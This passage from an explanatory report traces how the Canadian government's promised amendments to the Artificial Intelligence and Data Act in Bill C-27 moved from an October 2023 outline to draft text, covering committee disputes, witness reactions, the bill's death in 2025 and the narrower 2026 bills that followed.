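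Perkins's best example was the commissioner's role. In September Champagne had said "we will strengthen and clarify the role", but in the English annex the government only "would support amendments" on it. Perkins paraphrased this as "If you want to propose some amendments, go ahead." The English wording did change, but the French annex reads "chercherait à proposer" (would look to propose), the same phrase it uses for general-purpose systems. The covering letter also lists the commissioner's role among the planned amendments. Loose drafting or translation therefore explains the difference at least as well as a change of policy.

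Perkins did not mention a similar mismatch between the English and French wording on the definition of AI. In the English passage that Sookman quotes, the government "would be supportive of an amendment", while in French it "a l'intention de proposer" (intends to propose) the definition.

Champagne contradicted himself more strongly in describing the package as a whole. He had told the committee, "These are the amendments that we are proposing to the bill", but in the letter he wrote that "we are ready to work with committee members to develop amendments". The word "would" throughout the letter is less significant than Perkins suggested, because a minister cannot move amendments in committee himself. But an offer to develop amendments together is weaker than an announcement of what the government has decided. Perkins's conclusion that Champagne had misled the committee, either in person or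 in writing, goes too far, since the letter still covered all eight subjects, most of them more specifically.

Ryan Turnbull, the minister's parliamentary secretary, instead overstated the letter's detail when he called it "more detailed information" than members would find in "the legalese of actual amendments". The letter was easier to read than legal text, but it left out the definitions and cross-references that determine who must do what. Sébastien Lemire, of the Bloc Québécois, took a middle position. He called the letter "a worthwhile mea culpa", partly because Champagne had clarified that Quebec's privacy law would probably continue to apply there, but he still wanted the text of the amendments.

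### Reactions outside Parliament

Lawyers who advise companies were the most positive. Burns and colleagues wrote that the proposals "helpfully clarify" what high-impact means and advised organizations to start reviewing their practices. Imran Ahmad of Norton Rose Fulbright said the bill had needed these changes to win wider support from business, according to Tech Newsday's *Search engines, social media platforms to come under Canada's AI law* (2023). He thought the classes followed the EU's approach and showed that Champagne had listened to industry. The lawyers' clients mainly needed to know whether the Act would apply to them, and many could tell from the list of classes.

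Geist agreed that most of the list resembled the EU's, but the class on online content surprised him. He objected to treating the ranking of search results as comparable to bias in hiring or police use of AI, and thought Canada would be "an outlier" compared with the EU and the United States. The government had also insisted, during debate on a separate online streaming bill, that it would not regulate such algorithms. According to Sookman, the EU already required the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce their systems' risks, but under a separate law, the Digital Services Act of 2022. Europe had debated those rules at length, whereas Champagne had added the subject to an AI bill in a few lines. Sookman suspected an "obscure attempt to regulate online harms", and thought the government should leave that to the online harms bill it had already announced.

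Sookman's broader criticism was that the letter "does little to alleviate" AIDA's main defect, that it left all the key choices to regulation. He welcomed the removal of section 7 and the attempt to separate the roles, but found the classes so vague that "one has to guess what the Government actually intends to regulate". He also wrote that "all decisions" about which systems could be high-impact would still be made by regulation. This was an overstatement, because Parliament would have voted on the first seven classes. His argument is stronger for later additions to the list and for the content of the duties, because the cabinet would have had wide discretion over both. He suggested requiring both Houses to approve the most important regulations, which would have kept the framework flexible while giving Parliament a say.

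The lack of wording bothered even people who liked parts of the plan. According to the House of Commons of Canada, Privacy Commissioner Philippe Dufresne told the committee on 19 October that Champagne seemed ready to accept four of Dufresne's 15 recommendations. He welcomed this, but he was responding to a "stated position on the amendments being developed". Teresa Scassa, a law professor who had signed the joint letter, told IT World Canada by email that the committee and its witnesses would have to be satisfied with "an outline of what the government has in mind", and added, "It is frustrating." Testifying later in October, Geist said the government had answered criticism of its "skeleton" bill by promising more detail, "but we don't even have the language on that yet either", according to openparliament.ca.

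## From outline to legal text, and the end of the bill

On 17 October 2023, officials from Champagne's department came to answer questions about Bill C-27 and then sat through more than an hour of procedural debate. Rick Perkins had used the end of his speaking time to move a long motion, which the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 089* (2023) gives in full. It would have:

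- invited Champagne back for at least two hours and, if he did not agree within a week, asked the House for the power to order him to appear;
- summoned Simon Kennedy, the department's deputy minister, by 19 October;
- ordered the minister, his department and the Department of Justice to hand over the draft amendments by the same day;
- ordered the draft and final versions of Champagne's speaking notes;
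- ordered the House's own law clerk to produce any matching amendments drafted for Liberal members;
- stopped all meetings on the bill until the witnesses had appeared and the papers had arrived.

Perkins called this a compromise because he could have raised a question of privilege, a formal complaint that the minister had failed to produce documents the committee had ordered. The Liberals tried to adjourn the debate and lost six to five. Brian Masse of the NDP then proposed dropping the demand that the minister appear and asking only for the three privacy amendments, but the chair broke a tie by voting against the proposal.

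Sébastien Lemire of the Bloc Québécois wanted the drafts but would not vote to stop the hearings. He warned the government that he might change his mind if the material had not arrived by the following week. The Conservative Ryan Williams then moved to remove the stoppage from his own party's motion, and the committee agreed, six to five. Masse made another proposal, which kept only the order for the draft texts, limited it to the privacy part of the bill, and set the deadline at Friday, 20 October. All eleven voting members supported this, and then the motion as a whole.

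The motion's preamble stayed, so the five Liberals voted for a text in which the committee was "deeply concerned about the contradictions" in their minister's evidence.

The new order did not cover the AI amendments. Perkins had said the department could take another six weeks on those, because the committee was hearing the privacy witnesses first. The narrower order produced legal text in three days, whereas the committee's order of 28 September, which covered all eight amendments, had produced only an outline.

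### Whether the wording mattered

Perkins had opened the meeting by asking which words would change in section 5 of the CPPA, the Act's purpose clause. The section called for rules that recognized both people's right to privacy and businesses' need to handle personal data. Mark Schaan, a senior official, expected the drafters to call the right "fundamental". Perkins objected that the word "and" would still give privacy and business needs equal weight. Schaan answered that organizations could not meet their needs "at the expense of the fundamental right", but conceded that the Act would not include those words.

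The draft that Champagne sent on 20 October, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), added the one word and left the rest of the section unchanged. Schaan had already told members most of this. Perkins's real disagreement was with the policy. Privacy Commissioner Philippe Dufresne expected the word to have a considerable effect, and had told the committee on 19 October that it would signal to courts that the fundamental right should prevail in a clear conflict.

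The amendment on children is a better example of why members wanted the text. Champagne's covering letter described it as requiring "consideration of the special interests of minors". That phrase is not in the draft, which would have required organizations to consider the sensitivity of personal information, "including by reason of being in relation to a minor". But the bill already treated minors' information as sensitive, so the amendment mostly repeated an existing rule in a new place. Perkins's complaint that section 12 would not really change was therefore nearly true of the draft.

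His complaint that the flexibility on compliance agreements had disappeared turned out to be unfounded. The drafts would have let the Privacy Commissioner negotiate an agreement even after a formal inquiry had begun, and would have paused the inquiry and its deadline during the talks.

Champagne cautioned that the Department of Justice had not finished its legal and linguistic review, and that government members might adjust the wording after hearing witnesses. The opposition had asked for something close to this in September, a draft early enough for people to criticize it.

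### Testifying without the AI text

Dufresne appeared on 19 October, the day before the privacy drafts were available. When Perkins asked whether the minister had shared them with him, Dufresne replied, "I have the same information you have", according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 090* (2023). Bernard Généreux also acknowledged that Dufresne had not seen the final text, and asked him to keep sending the committee his views, according to openparliament.ca.

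Dufresne concentrated on what the minister had not offered to change. One of his points was that AIDA's definition of harm did not include harm to privacy, so a company would have had to assess a high-impact system for physical, psychological and economic risks but not for the risk to people's personal information. He wanted the privacy part of the bill to require companies to assess that risk too.

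Business groups had a harder time because they have to consult their members. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce, which represents more than 200,000 businesses, told the committee on 31 October that it was pleased with the direction of the AI amendments but could not "substantially comment on these until they are made public". It did comment on parts of AIDA that Champagne had not promised to amend. It objected to the criminal offences, which it said no other country had, and asked for a better definition of harm and 36 months to phase in the rules. It also urged the committee to let the privacy part go ahead while the government consulted further on AI.

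Witnesses could comment most precisely where the October letter gave proposed wording. On 9 November the technology lawyer Alexander Jarvie criticized the proposed definition of an AI system for departing from the OECD's and using the word "inference" in a "suboptimal way". François Joli-Coeur, another lawyer, thought the seven classes of high-impact system would capture too many systems of moderate risk. He wanted the definition of a high-impact system to include the risk of harm as well.

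But where the letter gave only a description, witnesses had to guess. Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who specializes in data and AI, told Lemire that the letter and the government's companion paper filled most of the gaps in AIDA, and that a bill containing all of it would probably be fairly good. Members could do little with this endorsement, because she then added, "I haven't seen it, and I don't know" (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence, Number 096*, 2023).

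### The AIDA text of 28 November

Champagne sent the AI amendments on 28 November, at the end of the six weeks Perkins had offered. The package from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) contained 14 motions and a 12-page guide to them. It came too late for the Chamber and the lawyers, who had already testified. Most of the AI witnesses would have the text if the committee kept to the plan Perkins had described, which was to spend roughly the first ten meetings on privacy. Champagne wrote that the amendments were "substantial and interlinked" and that members needed to review them as a whole, which was much the same argument the opposition had been making since September.

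**High-impact systems.** A schedule to the Act listed the same seven classes as in October. The main addition was a set of factors that the cabinet would have had to consider before changing the list: the risk of adverse effects on individuals, society and the economy, how severe and widespread those effects were, the circumstances of the people affected, and whether another law already regulated the use adequately. This partly answered the criticism that the cabinet's power had no limits. But the cabinet would only have had to consider the factors, and Parliament would still have had no vote on changes to the list.

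Severity was a factor in adding a class to the list, but not in deciding whether a particular system belonged to a class. According to the guide, a low-risk use within a listed class would need "correspondingly minimal mitigation effort". This was mostly a statement of intent, since regulations would set the effort required.

In October, critics could not tell why a law on private business listed courts and police. The guide explained that AIDA would cover the companies that sold or ran such systems, not the public bodies that used them. The class on social media and search engines remained, although the guide conceded that bias there would not necessarily have immediate effects on a person's health or livelihood.

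**International alignment.** The definition of an AI system was the one Jarvie had criticized, though the department now described it as closer to the OECD's new definition. More usefully, the duties would begin only when a system or model reached the market or went into use, so earlier research and development would be exempt. Scott Lamb, another lawyer who testified on 9 November, had asked for a distinction of this kind.

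The text also settled what counted as a substantial modification, perhaps more broadly than the department meant. The guide described changes "so substantial" that they altered how a system met its obligations. Under the motion, which did not use the word "substantial", any change that could make the safeguards less effective, or lead to different risks of harm or bias, would legally make the product a new system, and the duties that applied before release would apply again.

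Separate sections now covered those who supplied a machine-learning model, those who put a high-impact system on the market and those who ran one. Model suppliers would have to prepare a "model card", with contents set by regulation. An operator with good reason to think that a company earlier in the value chain had skipped its duties would have to make sure that someone met them.

The rules on serious incidents changed the most. In October, operators were to report them to both the developer and the AI and Data Commissioner. The November text required a report only to the commissioner, so a developer might not learn from the report that its product had failed. The operator would also have to shut the system down until it had fixed the safeguards. This applied when a system had caused serious harm, and also when the safeguards against such harm were found not to work, even if nobody had been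 hurt. The text still did not define "serious harm". The guide gave death and bodily harm as examples, but members would not have been voting on the guide.

The October outline set lighter duties for general-purpose systems than for high-impact systems. The November text removed much of the difference. Developers would have to deal with harm as well as bias before release, document how they handled their data and build in features for human oversight. They would also need a qualified third party to assess their compliance, which the text did not require for high-impact systems. This assessment was probably one of the costliest additions in the package, yet it does not appear in the guide's list of the main duties.

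The text confirmed that one system could be both general-purpose and high-impact. Under the guide, many developers were expected to block high-impact uses of their products, and to meet both sets of duties if they intended such a use. The guide was unclear about a chatbot whose developer had neither blocked it from sorting résumés nor intended it to do so.

The promise about the AI and Data Commissioner was the vaguest of the five AI promises in October, but it led to some of the largest changes in November. The commissioner would take over the minister's powers to demand records and order audits, and could also enter business premises, copy data and test systems. The minister could request an audit, but the commissioner would have to refuse, with written reasons, if there were no reasonable grounds for one. The commissioner would publish a report every year and could exchange information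 with other regulators, including the Privacy Commissioner.

The office would still be part of the department, and the minister would keep the power to order companies to fix or withdraw a system. Jarvie had argued for an independent regulator because AIDA left so much to regulation. The text also had a weakness the guide did not mention. If the minister designated no commissioner, the minister would exercise all of the commissioner's powers, and so could keep them by leaving the post empty.

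### What the text left open

Much of the Act still depended on regulations. Eight of the nine requirements a developer had to meet before releasing a general-purpose system referred to regulations that did not yet exist. The lists of duties for developers and operators also included a general requirement to take "all measures prescribed by regulation". The Act now named the steps a company had to take, such as an impact assessment, but did not specify how thorough they had to be.

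None of the 14 motions changed the penalties or the criminal offences, which both the Chamber and Piovesan had wanted removed or reconsidered. The fines for breaching sections 6 to 12 would therefore have applied to the new duties in those sections, including the ones for general-purpose systems. The motions also left the definition of harm unchanged, so Dufresne's point about privacy still stood.

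For the small company that sells hiring software, the text settled several questions the October letter had left open. Its existing product would have to comply by a date set in regulations. If it retrained the program on a new set of past hires in a way that could change the risk of bias, it would have to repeat its assessment and tests. If it also managed the system's operations, its accountability framework would have to explain how staff should report serious harm to the company. One law firm had read the October outline to mean that the affected individual would be told of such harm. The text ruled that out, so a rejected applicant would have had no right under this provision to learn that the software had failed. The text still gave managers no threshold for biased output.

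Champagne urged the committee to pass AIDA "now", and warned that otherwise AI systems would go unregulated in Canada "for many more years".

### The end of the bill and what followed

Bill C-27 died in committee when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, so none of the AIDA amendments became law. DLA Piper (2026) noted that this left Canada without broad federal AI regulation and delayed reform of its privacy law for a second time.

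The government has since split up the subjects that C-27 combined, as many critics had asked in 2023. On 15 June 2026, Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, introduced Bill C-36, which deals only with privacy. It would recognize privacy as a fundamental right and set higher standards for handling children's data (CFJC Today, *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children’s data, right to request deletion*, 2026). Two of Champagne's three privacy promises have therefore returned in some form. The bill drops the tribunal proposed in C-27 and would create a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission (Gowling WLG, *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation*, 2026). It was still awaiting a decision when Parliament returned that September (Rijo, *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, 2026).

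On AI itself, the government has chosen narrower laws. Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June 2026, would give the companies behind AI chatbots a duty to act responsibly. They would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and have a protocol for conversations involving suicide, self-harm or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). The bill comes closest to Champagne's promise on general-purpose systems, but it covers only one kind of product. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called it an important first step and said, as critics had said of AIDA, that its effect would depend on how the details were worked out.

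Other bills deal with particular uses of AI, such as deepfakes in elections, but none would recreate AIDA's general duties for high-impact systems. An employer's use of software to rank job applicants, for example, would not face the rules Champagne had proposed. With these bills before Parliament, Solomon said in June that the government had the tools it needed to address the problems undermining public trust in AI (The Logic, 2026). In September he promised a technology regulator "with teeth" (Nichols, 2026). On 3 December he was instead urging countries to set up a global AI safety board very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026).
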